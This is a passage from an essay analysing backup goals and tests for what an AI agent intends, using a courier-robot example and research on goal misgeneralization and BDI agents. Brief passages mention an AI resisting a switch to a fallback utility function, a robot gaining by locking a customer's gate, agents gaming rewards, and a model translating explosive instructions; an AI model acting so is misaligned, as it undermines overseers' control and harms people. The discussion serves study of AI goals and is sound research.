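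Bratman also requires agents to keep track of whether their intentions are succeeding and to tend to try again if they fail. In Lewis's case, he could trace a chain of dependence through assassin A's bullet because assassin B had given up for good by the time the bullet was in the air. But a courier robot that monitored its own progress would notice if its plan for Ada somehow vanished. It would then go back to the list, where it might find Ben. Early preemption of a goal is therefore often reversible, and a chain of dependence that runs through the plan may fail. Holding the Ben goal inactive avoids this problem.

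### Two plans in a race

Suppose instead that the courier has two planners, one for each customer, and that both start work when the parcel arrives. Whichever finishes first starts the motors, and the other then stops. Planning the trip to Ada takes two seconds and planning the trip to Ben takes five, so the robot normally leaves for Ada. This is late preemption: work on the backup is under way and stops only because the robot has already set off. The equations are:

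- Ada plan finished = Ada reachable
- Ben planning under way = Ben reachable
- Ben plan finished = Ben planning under way and Ada plan not finished
- Trip north = Ada plan finished or Ben plan finished

These equations have the same form as those for Suzy and Billy, and the same method works. If we hold fixed that the plan for Ben never finished and then remove Ada, the robot stays at home. Lewis's chains fail because if the plan for Ada vanished when half complete, the other planner would carry on and send the robot north three seconds later than usual.

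In the sense used here, an active goal guides what the agent does. Planning a trip to Ben could be seen as already pursuing that outcome, but it does not give the robot a second active goal, because the robot does nothing for Ben outside its own computer. The distinction is less clear for an agent whose planning is visible or uses significant resources.

The robot doesn't compare 9 with 5 in the race. It makes the better delivery only because the plan for Ada happens to finish first. If roadworks made her route so complicated that planning it took six seconds, the robot would leave for Ben even though it could still reach Ada. The courier with the list would still leave for Ada, four seconds later than usual. So slowing work on the active goal, without blocking it, can make a backup take over if the two are in a race, but not if the backup is waiting its turn.

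### Two finished plans

A more careful courier finishes both plans, compares their values and carries out the better one. Like the sergeant's order, the plan for Ben is complete when the robot leaves, but the plan for Ada trumps it. In a footnote to *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) suggest something similar, that an agent could have a changing set of priorities and drop a goal that conflicts with a higher-priority one.

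If our model includes only the two finished plans and the trip, both plans are present and either is sufficient for going north. The model has no inactive backup to hold fixed, so Halpern's definition treats the case as overdetermination. We can correct this by adding the step at which the robot selects a plan. The robot carries out the plan for Ben only if there is no plan for Ada, so it did not carry out the plan for Ben on the undisturbed trip. If we hold that fact fixed, the trip depends on Ada again. Lewis could not be sure that the soldiers' brains contained such a step, but an engineer can look for one in a program.

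Lewis's idea of influence gives the same answer without the extra step. If Ada moves three doors along, the robot's trip ends three doors along, but if Ben moves, the trip doesn't change. A tester who could see only the road would miss this too. Unlike the major's rank, the plan for Ada takes priority only within limits. Raising the value of serving Ben from 6 to 9 changes nothing, but raising it to 11 makes a trip to him worth 10, and the robot goes to him instead.

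### How quickly the backup takes over

All three couriers go north if Ada drops out, but they do not all leave at the same time. Suppose the robot learns that she is away one second after the parcel arrives, while it is still planning:

| How the courier works | Normal departure | Departure if Ada drops out at 1 second | Delay after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works down a list (early preemption) | 2 seconds | 6 seconds | 5 seconds |
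| Races two planners (late preemption) | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Compares finished plans (trumping) | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 4 seconds |

The courier with the list starts planning for Ben only when it learns that Ada is unreachable, so it needs the full five seconds. The racing courier has already done one second of that planning, so it needs only four more. More generally, let *p* be the time needed to plan a trip to Ben, and *b* the time from the start of planning until the robot learns that Ada is unreachable. The delay after the block is *p* under early preemption and *p* - *b* under late preemption. A late-preempted backup should therefore take over sooner, by the length of its head start.

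A tester who doesn't know *p* cannot learn much from a single delay, but can repeat the test and block Ada at different times. If the tester blocks Ada after half a second in one test and after one and a half seconds in another, the courier with the list takes five seconds both times, while the racing courier takes 4.5 seconds and then 3.5. If the racing courier's two planners share a processor equally, its delay shrinks only half as fast, because the planner for Ben does half a second's work in each second before the block.

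This prediction holds only if the block comes during planning. If the robot knows from the start that Ada is away, *b* is zero and there is no difference. Once the robot has left, the unfinished plan for Ben helps only if the robot has kept it. A robot that remembered the route from last week could also switch to Ben almost at once, without having planned for him today. But its delay would be equally short whenever the block came, so varying the timing of the block would distinguish it from a robot that had started planning for Ben today.

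Timing can also help when the choice of road shows no difference. In the same-road version, blocking Ada does not change whether the first two couriers go north, but it makes them leave three or four seconds later. This is like Paul's point that Suzy's throw made the bottle shatter sooner. Timing would not help with the courier that compares finished plans, because it leaves after five seconds in any case.

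Researchers already measure delays of this sort in AI agents. In one experiment in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents had a main search tool and a slower, more expensive backup to use if the main one gave no useful results. The experimenters made the main tool fail and recorded how many actions each model took before it first switched. They counted a model as switching if it used the backup by its fourth action on at least half the questions. Both tools served the goal of answering the question, but the same measure could be used for a change of goal.

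### What the agent has to believe

A backup goal takes over exactly when the agent believes that the active goal's outcome is unreachable and the backup's is still within reach. The couriers switch to Ben when they come to believe that Ada is away, which may not be when she leaves. If nobody tells the robot that she has left, it will drive to an empty house. If someone falsely tells it that she has gone out, it will go to Ben while she waits at home.

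Cohen and Levesque's theory makes belief the condition for giving up a goal. In the version that Levesque and colleagues use, an agent has a *persistent goal* to bring about an outcome, relative to some reason for wanting it, if:

- it believes that the outcome has not yet happened;
- it wants the outcome to happen at some point;
- it will go on wanting this until it believes that the outcome has happened, that it never will, or that the reason no longer holds.

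If the courier believes that Ada has her parcel, it has finished. If it believes that she can never get it, it tries to deliver to Ben instead. If it believes that the sender has cancelled the order, it stays at home because it has no reason to deliver to either of them. A tester who blocked delivery to Ada by cancelling the order would therefore see no sign of the backup goal. The block has to make the first outcome unattainable without removing the agent's reasons for pursuing its goals.

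*On Acting Together* also gives an example in which a false belief causes the switch. One driver is leading another towards home. When the leader makes a turn, the follower wrongly concludes that the leader can no longer show the way and makes other plans for getting home.

Levesque and colleagues call this kind of commitment fanatical. An agent that weighs chances would give up sooner. In the split-road version, suppose the courier is sure that Ben is at home but gives Ada only a probability *c* of being at home. Driving north is worth 10*c* - 1 on average and driving south is worth 5, so a courier that weighs chances goes to Ben if *c* is below 0.6. A fanatical courier would still try Ada at a probability of 0.1. For the courier that weighs chances, an unreachable outcome is the extreme case, where *c* is 0, and a tester could bring out its backup goal just by lowering *c* below 0.6.

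Other agents give up later than they should. The main finding of *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* is that judging search results useless rarely led tool-using agents to stop searching. The researchers also tried a rule that disabled the main search tool after five such judgements in a row and told the model that only the backup or a final answer remained. Cohen and Levesque describe how a rational agent gives up a goal, but a real agent may hold the belief that should make it stop and still carry on. An agent whose behaviour does not change after a block may therefore still have a backup goal but be slow to turn to it.

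### Backup goals with a different trigger

Some AI safety proposals would deliberately give a system a backup goal. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) suggests research on layered goals, in which a simpler, less ambitious "backup goal" takes over if the top layer does not meet certain safety criteria. Caspar Oesterheld made a related proposal for backup utility functions (a utility function assigns a value to each outcome). As *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* describes it, the AI would fall back on a second, more cautious function if the first one failed.

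A fault in the goal itself triggers these backups. Ada's absence is not a fault in the courier's goal, so a system built this way might not change its behavior if a tester only blocked what it was pursuing. The right trigger is also hard to specify. Gloor points out that people with different values would have to agree on the safety criteria, and that the backup would have to take over in the right circumstances.

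*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* suggests combining the two functions into one with conditions, which might give the AI less reason to resist the switch. The courier already has a goal of this form, since serving Ben is worth 6 only if Ada gets nothing. But the values have to be right, because if serving Ben were worth 12 whenever Ada was unreachable, a robot that could easily lock her gate would have a reason to do so.

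### Suspended goals in agent programs

In many agent programs, an inactive goal is an explicit entry in memory. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs, which engineers have used for tasks such as air traffic control, represent what an agent believes, what it wants and what it has committed to. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2014), in *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents*, describe how such a program can manage its goals as circumstances change. A goal of reaching some state has a context in which it applies, a condition for success and a condition for failure. In their example, a Mars rover has the goal of exploring a rock called Soufflé. The goal applies from dawn, succeeds when the rover has explored the rock and fails if dusk comes first.

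An early-preempted backup is easy to write in this form. The Ben goal would apply when Ada was unreachable, succeed when Ben had the parcel, and fail if he was unreachable too. The goal would be in the program from the beginning but have no effect until its context (Ada being unreachable) became true.

A *suspended* goal is one the agent was pursuing and has set aside. Harland and colleagues have the agent store the decision to suspend a goal as a belief, so a programmer could find it without running a test. When the agent resumes the goal, it checks whether its old plans still work and either continues them or starts again. A suspended goal can therefore take over quickly, as a late-preempted one can, unless the world has changed too much. The agent can also *drop* a goal, discarding it at once, or *abort* it, cleaning up first. To abort an experiment, for example, the rover would tell mission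 control that it was abandoning it.

A suspended goal is not necessarily a backup goal. *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, by Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, describes a robot called Alpha that is searching for survivors of an air crash. Alpha suspends the search when it finds someone with a broken leg, helps carry the survivor to base, and then resumes searching. Later it sets off to help another robot, learns on the way that the survivor is already safe, and goes back to searching. In both cases Alpha resumes the search because it is no longer needed for the rescue, whereas it would turn to a backup goal if the rescue became impossible. A suspended goal also doesn't always resume immediately. After another rescue, Alpha has thirty minutes of battery left and a journey of at least fifteen minutes ahead of it, so it recharges first.

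### Goals and plans that resemble backups

A *backup plan* is another way of reaching the same outcome. If the road to Ada is closed and the robot courier takes a canal path to her door, it has changed its plan but kept its goal. To reveal a backup goal, a tester has to close every route to Ada that the courier knows of. The distinction depends on how broadly we describe the goal. If the courier's goal is to give the parcel to somebody, going to Ben is another way of achieving it. That leaves open whether the second-best outcome is a goal of its own.

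A *successor goal* becomes active when the agent achieves its current goal. The courier might go to its charging point once Ada has her parcel. Like the Ben goal, charging is something the robot is not pursuing yet, but it follows success instead of failure.

Some goals arise whether another goal succeeds or fails. In the theory of joint action that Levesque and colleagues propose, two agents commit to a shared goal. If one of them privately discovers that they have achieved it, or that it is impossible, that agent acquires a new goal of making sure the other knows. A tester who only blocked the shared goal would think the new goal was a backup, and it does fit the definition. But it is a poor substitute for the shared goal. If you are leading another driver home and get lost, telling them so does not get them home. The tester would also have to let the agents succeed to discover that the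 new goal appears in both cases.

A *cued goal* becomes active because of something unrelated to whether the current goal is reachable. Harland and colleagues' rover may suspend an experiment if it sees a green rock, because green rocks are worth investigating. Suppose a tester blocks its way to Soufflé with a green boulder. The rover examines the boulder, and the tester wrongly concludes that this was its backup goal. The rover would have examined the boulder even if it had been beside the path, so the tester could discover the mistake by putting it there.

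Sometimes the block produces the cue. The rover also has a standing goal of keeping its battery at 10% or more, and if the charge falls below that, it sets out to restore it to 30%. If a blocked path sends the rover on a long detour, it may run low and turn back to recharge. The block would then have led to the recharging, but only because the detour drained the battery, and a freshly charged rover would have kept going.

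## What guarantee and blocking tests find when there is a backup goal

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner begin with the simple rule that people intend an outcome if they would not have acted had the act made no difference to it. Applied as a blocking test, the rule fails for the same-road courier, which goes north even without Ada. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give up the rule for a different reason: people sometimes have two good reasons for the same act. They replace it with a form of the guarantee test, which works despite the courier's backup goal.

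### Two reasons for one bomb

In a second version of the story, Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and each death is worth 50 to him. Going to jail would lower his payoff by 200, and he thinks he has a one in ten chance of being caught, so planting the bomb carries an expected loss of 20. He is clearly trying to kill both of them, but under the simple rule he intends neither death. If Rufus were wearing a bomb-proof vest, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, since his expected payoff would be 50 - 20 = 30, compared with 0 if he didn't. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, Louis would still get more by planting the bomb. Both results also hold with Rufus and Sibella swapped.

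The solution is to guarantee more than one outcome at a time:

| Deaths that will happen anyway | Louis plants the bomb | Louis does not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 0 |
| Rufus's only | 80 | 50 |
| Sibella's only | 80 | 50 |
| Both | 80 | 100 |

Louis stops only when both deaths are certain. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's full definition, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it belongs to a set that meets two conditions:

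- If everything in the set were fixed as the act would leave it, some alternative would be at least as good as the act.
- No smaller set inside it would have been enough.

Without the condition about smaller sets, side effects would count as intended. When Louis wanted only Rufus dead, guaranteeing both deaths would have stopped him, but so would guaranteeing Rufus's death alone, so Sibella's death does not count as intended.

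The definition also covers reasons that are each too weak to act on alone. Ward and colleagues describe Alice giving to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 6 to her and the gift costs 7. She gets 18 - 7 = 11 by giving. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she would get only 6 by keeping her money, so she would still give. If two were guaranteed, she would get 12 by keeping it, so she would stop. Any two of the benefits therefore form a minimal set whose guarantee would make her stop. Each benefit belongs to such a set, so she intends all three. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which belongs to no minimal set.

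Louis's case is overdetermination, not preemption. He plants the bomb because he wants both deaths, and neither wish keeps the other inactive. The courier makes its trip for Ada alone. The guarantee test separates the two cases, because Louis still plants the bomb when Rufus's death is certain, whereas the courier stays home when Ada is sure to get her parcel.

Algebra shows why the blocking test cannot separate them. Suppose an act achieves several results worth *V* in total and has a downside of *k*, the only alternative is to do nothing, and the tester picks out one result worth *v*. If that result is guaranteed, the agent gets *V* - *k* by acting and *v* by doing nothing. If it is blocked, the agent gets *V* - *v* - *k* by acting and 0 by doing nothing. In both tests the agent has a reason to carry on only if *V* - *v* is more than *k*, meaning that everything else the act achieves outweighs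 the downside. So when values add up, as Louis's do, the two tests agree, and for Louis both are misleading. The courier's values don't add up this way, because serving Ben is worth 6 only if Ada gets nothing. Blocking Ada's parcel therefore adds 6 to the calculation, and guaranteeing it does not.

### From values to behaviour

Ward and colleagues build on this definition. They describe an agent as choosing a *policy*, a rule that states what to do given what the agent observes. The agent intends an outcome of its policy if the outcome belongs to a minimal set for which

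value of the chosen policy ≤ value of some alternative policy, with the outcomes in the set fixed as the chosen policy would leave them.

Both values are averages over whatever the agent is unsure of, based on its own beliefs and preferences. When chance is involved, the definition fixes outcomes only when the agent's choice matters. In one example, a spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield, which may be to the east or the west. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause that.

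A tester rarely knows an agent's beliefs and preferences, so there is also a behavioural definition that uses an experiment instead of comparing values. The tester ensures that a minimal set of outcomes will turn out as they would under the agent's policy, whatever the agent does, and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, it counts as having intended those outcomes. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) still uses this definition to distinguish deception from misleading someone by accident.

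Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree on two assumptions. The agent must choose the best policy under every intervention, and it must keep to its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative. The proof is short:

1. Fixing outcomes as the chosen policy would leave them does not change what that policy is worth.
2. If the agent nevertheless switches to another policy, that policy must now be at least as good as the original one was. This is the condition in the definition based on values.
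3. Conversely, if some alternative is now better, an agent that always chooses the best policy will abandon the original. If the two are equally good, the second assumption makes it switch.

The first step uses *consistency*, the principle that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves every other variable unchanged (*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, 2026).

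The theorem also requires the tester and the agent to see the situation in the same way. Ward and colleagues support this assumption by citing a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that a sufficiently adaptable agent's behaviour reveals a causal model of its environment. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that this result takes the agent's values as given and recovers only the model. Recovering both from behaviour alone is impossible without further assumptions. Someone testing for a goal does not yet know the agent's values, so the result gives less support than it seems to. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* considers it unlikely that language model agents meet strong assumptions such as perfect choice and perfect generalisation.

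### Single interventions on the courier

The courier robot meets all the assumptions by design. It can take the parcel to Ada (worth 9), take it to Ben (worth 5) or stay at home (worth 0), so it goes to Ada. If Ada's delivery is guaranteed, staying at home is worth 10, which is more than 9, so the robot stays at home. Guaranteeing one outcome was enough to change its choice, so the set is minimal and the robot intends to serve Ada. It does not intend to serve Ben, because he gets nothing on this trip.

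If Ada is already out of reach, the robot goes to Ben for 5. If Ben's delivery were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth 6, so the robot now intends to serve Ben. Its intention has changed, although its values are the same in both situations.

A tester can guarantee or block either delivery, which makes four single interventions:

| Intervention | To Ada | To Ben | Stay | Road, same-road version | Road, split-road version |
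|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | 0 | North | North |
| Ada guaranteed | 9 | 9 | 10 | None | None |
| Ada blocked | -1 | 5 | 0 | North | South |
| Ben guaranteed | 9 | 5 | 6 | North | North |
| Ben blocked | 9 | -1 | 0 | North | North |

In the same-road version, only guaranteeing Ada's parcel changes what the tester sees. In the split-road version, blocking her parcel does too, and it also reveals the goal of serving Ben, because the robot turns south. Guaranteeing or blocking Ben's delivery doesn't reveal this goal in either version, so a tester who used those tests to learn whether the robot cared about Ben would conclude that it did not.

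Guaranteeing Ada's parcel shows that the robot was acting for her, without activating the Ben goal. Blocking it can activate the Ben goal, which can hide that the robot was acting for Ada.

Consistency explains the difference. On an undisturbed trip, the Ben goal stays inactive because Ada gets her parcel. A guarantee leaves that outcome unchanged, so the Ben goal stays inactive even if the robot stays at home. A block stops Ada from getting her parcel, and consistency doesn't determine what happens when a variable takes a new value.

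This depends on what triggers the backup. A badly written robot might turn to Ben whenever it was not pursuing Ada, whatever the reason. It would then make a pointless trip to Ben after Ada had been served, and the guarantee test would fail too. The result also depends on how the tester arranges the guarantee. If a neighbour brings Ada a parcel and then takes her out to lunch, a robot that knows only that she is out will treat the guarantee as a block.

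Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise another problem for blocking tests. If a maze contains no cheese, no route is better than any other for finding it, and a mouse that wants cheese may behave just like a mouse that is wandering at random. Likewise, once Ada is out of reach, every option is equally useless for serving her. The robot's behavior then depends on its other goals and on how much effort a trip takes, so the tester can learn about a goal of serving Ada only by comparing that behavior with what the robot did before.

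They also ask how finely we should describe a goal, such as whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese. The guarantee test partly answers this for the courier. When Ben's parcel is guaranteed, the courier still goes to Ada, because her delivery is worth more. If its goal were only that somebody should get a parcel, it would stop once Ben's was guaranteed.

### When success activates another goal

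A goal that follows success causes the opposite problem. Suppose the robot has no interest in Ben, but there is a charging point to the north as well, and recharging is worth 3 once Ada has her parcel and nothing before. On a normal day the robot goes first to Ada and then to the charging point. A tester guarantees Ada's parcel and watches only the road on the first trip. The robot can now get 10 + 3 - 1 = 12 by going to recharge and 10 by staying, so it goes north, and the tester wrongly concludes that Ada did not matter. Blocking the delivery to Ada would have given the right answer, because the robot would have had no reason to go anywhere.

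Both tests fail under a more ordinary change to the robot's values. Suppose the robot still has one parcel and no interest in recharging, but serving Ben is worth 6 whether or not Ada has been served. If Ada is guaranteed a parcel, the robot takes its own to Ben, for a total value of 10 + 6 - 1 = 15. If Ada is away, the robot also takes its parcel to Ben, for a total value of 6 - 1 = 5.

| What the robot values besides serving Ada | Undisturbed | Ada guaranteed | Ada blocked |
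|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | North | Stays | Stays |
| Ben, if Ada gets nothing | North | Stays | North |
| Recharging, once Ada is served | North | North | Stays |
| Ben, whether or not Ada is served | North | North | North |

The robot in the last row takes its parcel to Ada whenever it can, but neither the guarantee test nor the blocking test on Ada changes which road it takes. A robot that had never cared about Ada would give the same results. To tell the two robots apart, the tester would have to combine interventions or be able to see the doors.

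These failures do not contradict Ward and colleagues' theorem. Going north to recharge and going north to serve Ada are different policies, so in the theorem's terms the robot did change its behaviour. The tester missed the change because both policies use the same road. The theorem is about what an agent chooses, so a tester who sees only part of the choice needs a separate reason to think a change would be visible.

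### Guarantee tests on trained systems

Ward and colleagues tried their test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that the model had intended the user to get medical help. Recommending aspirin resembles a goal that an agent turns to after achieving its first one, since the model did so only once help was certain. This second goal did not hide the first, because the testers could read the whole answer.

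In another demonstration, the model was instructed to make a user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

A third result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading is that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives, and stopped because the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On either explanation, the guarantee led to the refusal by naming C-4. A tester could check this by naming the explosive without claiming that the user already knew the recipe. If the model still refused,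 the guarantee would not be the reason.

The CoinRun experiments came earlier and used much simpler agents. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) first reported the agent that ignored the coin. It also found that agents ignored the coin less often when its position varied more often in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that fairly little variety was enough. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere.

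Ward and colleagues conclude that the first agent did not intend to get the coin, then add the weaker conclusion that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. The weaker conclusion is safer because the agent, like Louis, could have had two reasons, the coin and the end of the level, and carried on for one after the other was settled. To rule this out, a tester would have to guarantee combinations of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues say is not feasible. The intervention was also weaker than a true guarantee. Reaching the coin ended the episode in the training levels, so a coin placed nearby was easy to get but not yet certain. But an agent that runs past a coin it could easily have collected can hardly have wanted it much, so this seems only to strengthen the usual reading that the agent was not pursuing the coin. The test cannot show whether the agent would have turned to the coin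 if a wall had cut off the end of the level.

An agent may also fail to reach a target because it lacks the ability. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by measuring how well low-scoring agents do at the unintended goal. In a game where a mouse uses keys to open chests, some levels have at most three chests within reach. A mouse carrying more than three keys in one of these levels probably values keys too highly, and it is clearly able to collect things.

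More recent tests cover many more situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, then trained most of them again with a different target. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 attempts. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. After the second round of training, agents still placed some value on what they had learned to value in the first.

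This method neither guarantees nor blocks either object, but a ranking can still provide evidence about backups, because an object that an agent passes over in one maze may be the one it heads for when the alternative is less attractive. However, the ranking does not show that the two objects are separate goals. Brown and Young found that agents favoured objects that shared features with their training target, especially its shape. An agent that goes to a red cross, and to a blue cross if there is no red one, may just be pursuing crosses.

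### Backups outside the agent

The courier robot's backup goal would lead it to make the same trip north but not to achieve the result it was after, because it would take the parcel to Ben and Ada would get nothing. The case is different when something outside the agent would reproduce the result itself.

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends an outcome, then its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Their definition of an actual cause allows some facts to be held fixed, as they were when Suzy's throw was counted as a cause, but the proof does not use this. It establishes simple dependence, meaning that the outcome would not have happened under some alternative decision. So nobody can intentionally cause something they believe will happen whatever they do.

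They count this as an improvement on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. In their example, a program recommends videos to keep people watching, and a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The earlier definition implies that the program intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep, because that is the best possible outcome for the program, even though it cannot influence whether the user falls asleep. The new definition does not have this implication.

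The result is harder to accept in the case of the two assassins. Assassin A knows that B will shoot if she does not, so she believes that the dictator will die whatever she does. By Ward and colleagues' definition, she does not intentionally cause his death when she shoots him. One could defend this result by replying that if she wanted only his death, and shooting was any trouble, she would have left it to B. Perhaps she wanted to keep her side of the agreement, or to be the one who killed him. But she aimed carefully at his heart, and it is strange to say that she did not intentionally cause his death.

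*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a different test, proposed by the legal theorist Antony Duff. Under this test, agents intend the effects without which they would consider their action a failure. If A's bullet missed, she would consider her shot a failure, so she intended the death even with B standing by. The courier's trip to Ada would likewise be a failure if Ada got nothing, whatever happened to Ben. Duff's test gives the more natural answer in both cases, but applying it requires knowing what the agent would count as failure, which is hard to observe in a robot and harder in a trained neural network.

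An outside backup causes this problem only if the agent knows about it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case, also from Frankfurt, in which Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, a man named Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. Jones is unsure what Black wants or could make him do, so as far as he knows, Smith's death may depend on the poison, and he can intend it. Blame may differ, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not always base it on what the agent actually believes. If Black was certain to succeed, their measure gives Jones zero blame, even though he intended to kill Smith.

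### Plans with more than one step

So far the courier has known who is at home before setting out. Suppose instead that Ada and Ben live on the same road and the courier finds out only at Ada's door whether she is in. Its best plan is to go north and give the parcel to Ada if she is in, or to Ben if she isn't. If she is in four days out of five, the plan is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 - 1 = 8.2.

Whether the robot intends to serve Ben now depends on what we compare this plan with. Suppose the alternative is staying at home. Guaranteeing Ada's parcel on the days she is in then gives the robot 8, which is not quite enough to keep it there. Guaranteeing Ben's parcel on the other days as well raises this to 9.2, which is enough, so both deliveries belong to the minimal set. But if Ada is in nine days out of ten, the plan is worth 8.6 and guaranteeing her parcel alone gives the robot 9. Ben's delivery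 is then no longer in the set, because the small chance of serving him would not justify the trip.

Another comparison is with a plan that differs only at the door, where the robot brings the parcel home if Ada is out. The original plan adds only Ben's delivery, so guaranteeing that delivery makes the two plans equally good, however rarely Ada is out. This comparison seems better for finding a backup goal because it isolates the choice that the backup goal affects. In either comparison, the robot can intentionally serve Ben only on days when Ada is out.

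Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of alternatives open for similar reasons. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress her. Their definition would treat the courier differently from Ward and colleagues', though, because under theirs an agent intends a result only if it regards that result as the best its act might produce. If the variable is who gets the parcel, the best result is that Ada gets it, so the robot would never intend to serve Ben under this plan, even while handing him the parcel. Ward and colleagues' verdict is more plausible, since the robot gives Ben the parcel on purpose.

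All these calculations treat the plan as a single choice made at the start. Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to one decision and leave multiple decisions to future work. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes the same limit in earlier research on agents' incentives. The restriction matters when a tester intervenes halfway through the plan. If Ada's parcel arrives by another route after the robot has left home, the robot can no longer change its decision to set out, but it can still decide what to do at the houses. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) shows how to build complex interventions from basic ones without assuming that they all come before, or all after, an agent settles on its policy.

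One way to extend the analysis is to take each decision separately. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method to stop AI agents from gaming their rewards over several steps, does this with a test based on causal graphs. An agent may have an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that thing to something it values. Ward and colleagues prove that intention also requires such a path. But Ada's delivery and Ben's delivery are both on such paths, so the graph shows which outcomes might be goals but not which one is active.

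Another approach follows the agent through time. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) measures how much difference an agent could make to an outcome and how close its choices come to the best way of reaching it. It calls the second measure the intention quotient. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that develops the idea, counts an agent as committed to a goal if this quotient stays high unless the agent believes that it has reached the goal or no longer can. If the agent has a backup goal, the quotient for that goal should rise when the first goal becomes unreachable and its quotient falls.

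In the same-road version, though, each step north brings the robot closer to both customers, so both quotients are high from the start. When the evidence from one journey is weak, the 2023 method generates similar scenarios and averages the results. Scenarios with Ben's house to the south would help. Scenarios in which Ada is away would provide little evidence about the robot's commitment to her, because it could not get her a parcel whatever it did.

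*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) offers more general tools for modelling repeated decisions. Its methods break a long problem into stages and can solve the last stage first. For the courier, this means working out the value of the choice at the door, then using it to decide whether to set out. The models can also include how an agent forms memories, which would matter for a robot that had to remember an unfinished plan for Ben.

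This leaves open how to treat several agents acting together. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes that existing work on intention and goal-directedness does not formally cover groups. The two assassins may share the goal of killing the dictator, and if we treated them as one agent, his death would depend on what that agent did. The pair would then intend his death, even though, by Ward and colleagues' definition, the assassin who shot him did not.

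## Having a motive and acting on it: the dispute over mixed moral motives

Moral philosophers were arguing about acts with two motives, each sufficient on its own, long before anyone defined intention with causal models. They wanted to know whether such acts deserve moral credit, so they had to decide whether someone can have a motive, do what it favours and still not be acting on it. The same-road courier is in this position when it goes north for Ada, since going north would also let it serve Ben.

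### Davidson's "because"

In the introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson recalls that he wrote his 1963 essay *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* against a widely accepted view that reasons explain acts without causing them. On his account, a reason combines a want and a belief. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes the switch will turn it on.

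Having the right wants and beliefs is not enough to make them the reason for the act. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes the central passage, where Davidson says a person can have a reason and perform the act, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". Something must make it true that the person acted *because* of the reason, and Davidson saw no candidate other than causation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives his argument as follows: we have many reasons for what we do, and only a causal account can pick out the one we acted on.

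This does not solve the problem of backups, because it leaves open how to recognise a cause when the act would have happened without it. The reason must also cause the act in the right way, which, as Speaks notes, is difficult to specify. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could do this by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His want and belief caused him to loosen it, but he did not do so intentionally.

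### Henson's two models

Immanuel Kant held that a right act has *moral worth*, meaning that it reflects well on the agent, only if the agent does it from duty. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change because cheating would be bad for business does the right thing, but the act has no moral worth. Kant thought the same of a kind man who helps people because he enjoys it. The man's act has moral worth only when grief has taken away any wish to help and he helps anyway because it is his duty. The poet Friedrich Schiller joked that someone who served his friends with pleasure would have to learn to despise them before his help could have moral worth.

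Richard Henson's paper *What Kant Might Have Said* (1979) asked about people who have both motives. Banham (2011), in *Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth*, lists three answers that Henson thought Kant could have given:

- The person acts from duty if respect for duty was present and would have been enough.
- The person does not act from duty if an inclination also favoured the act.
- Both motives may be present, and this does not show which one the person acted on.

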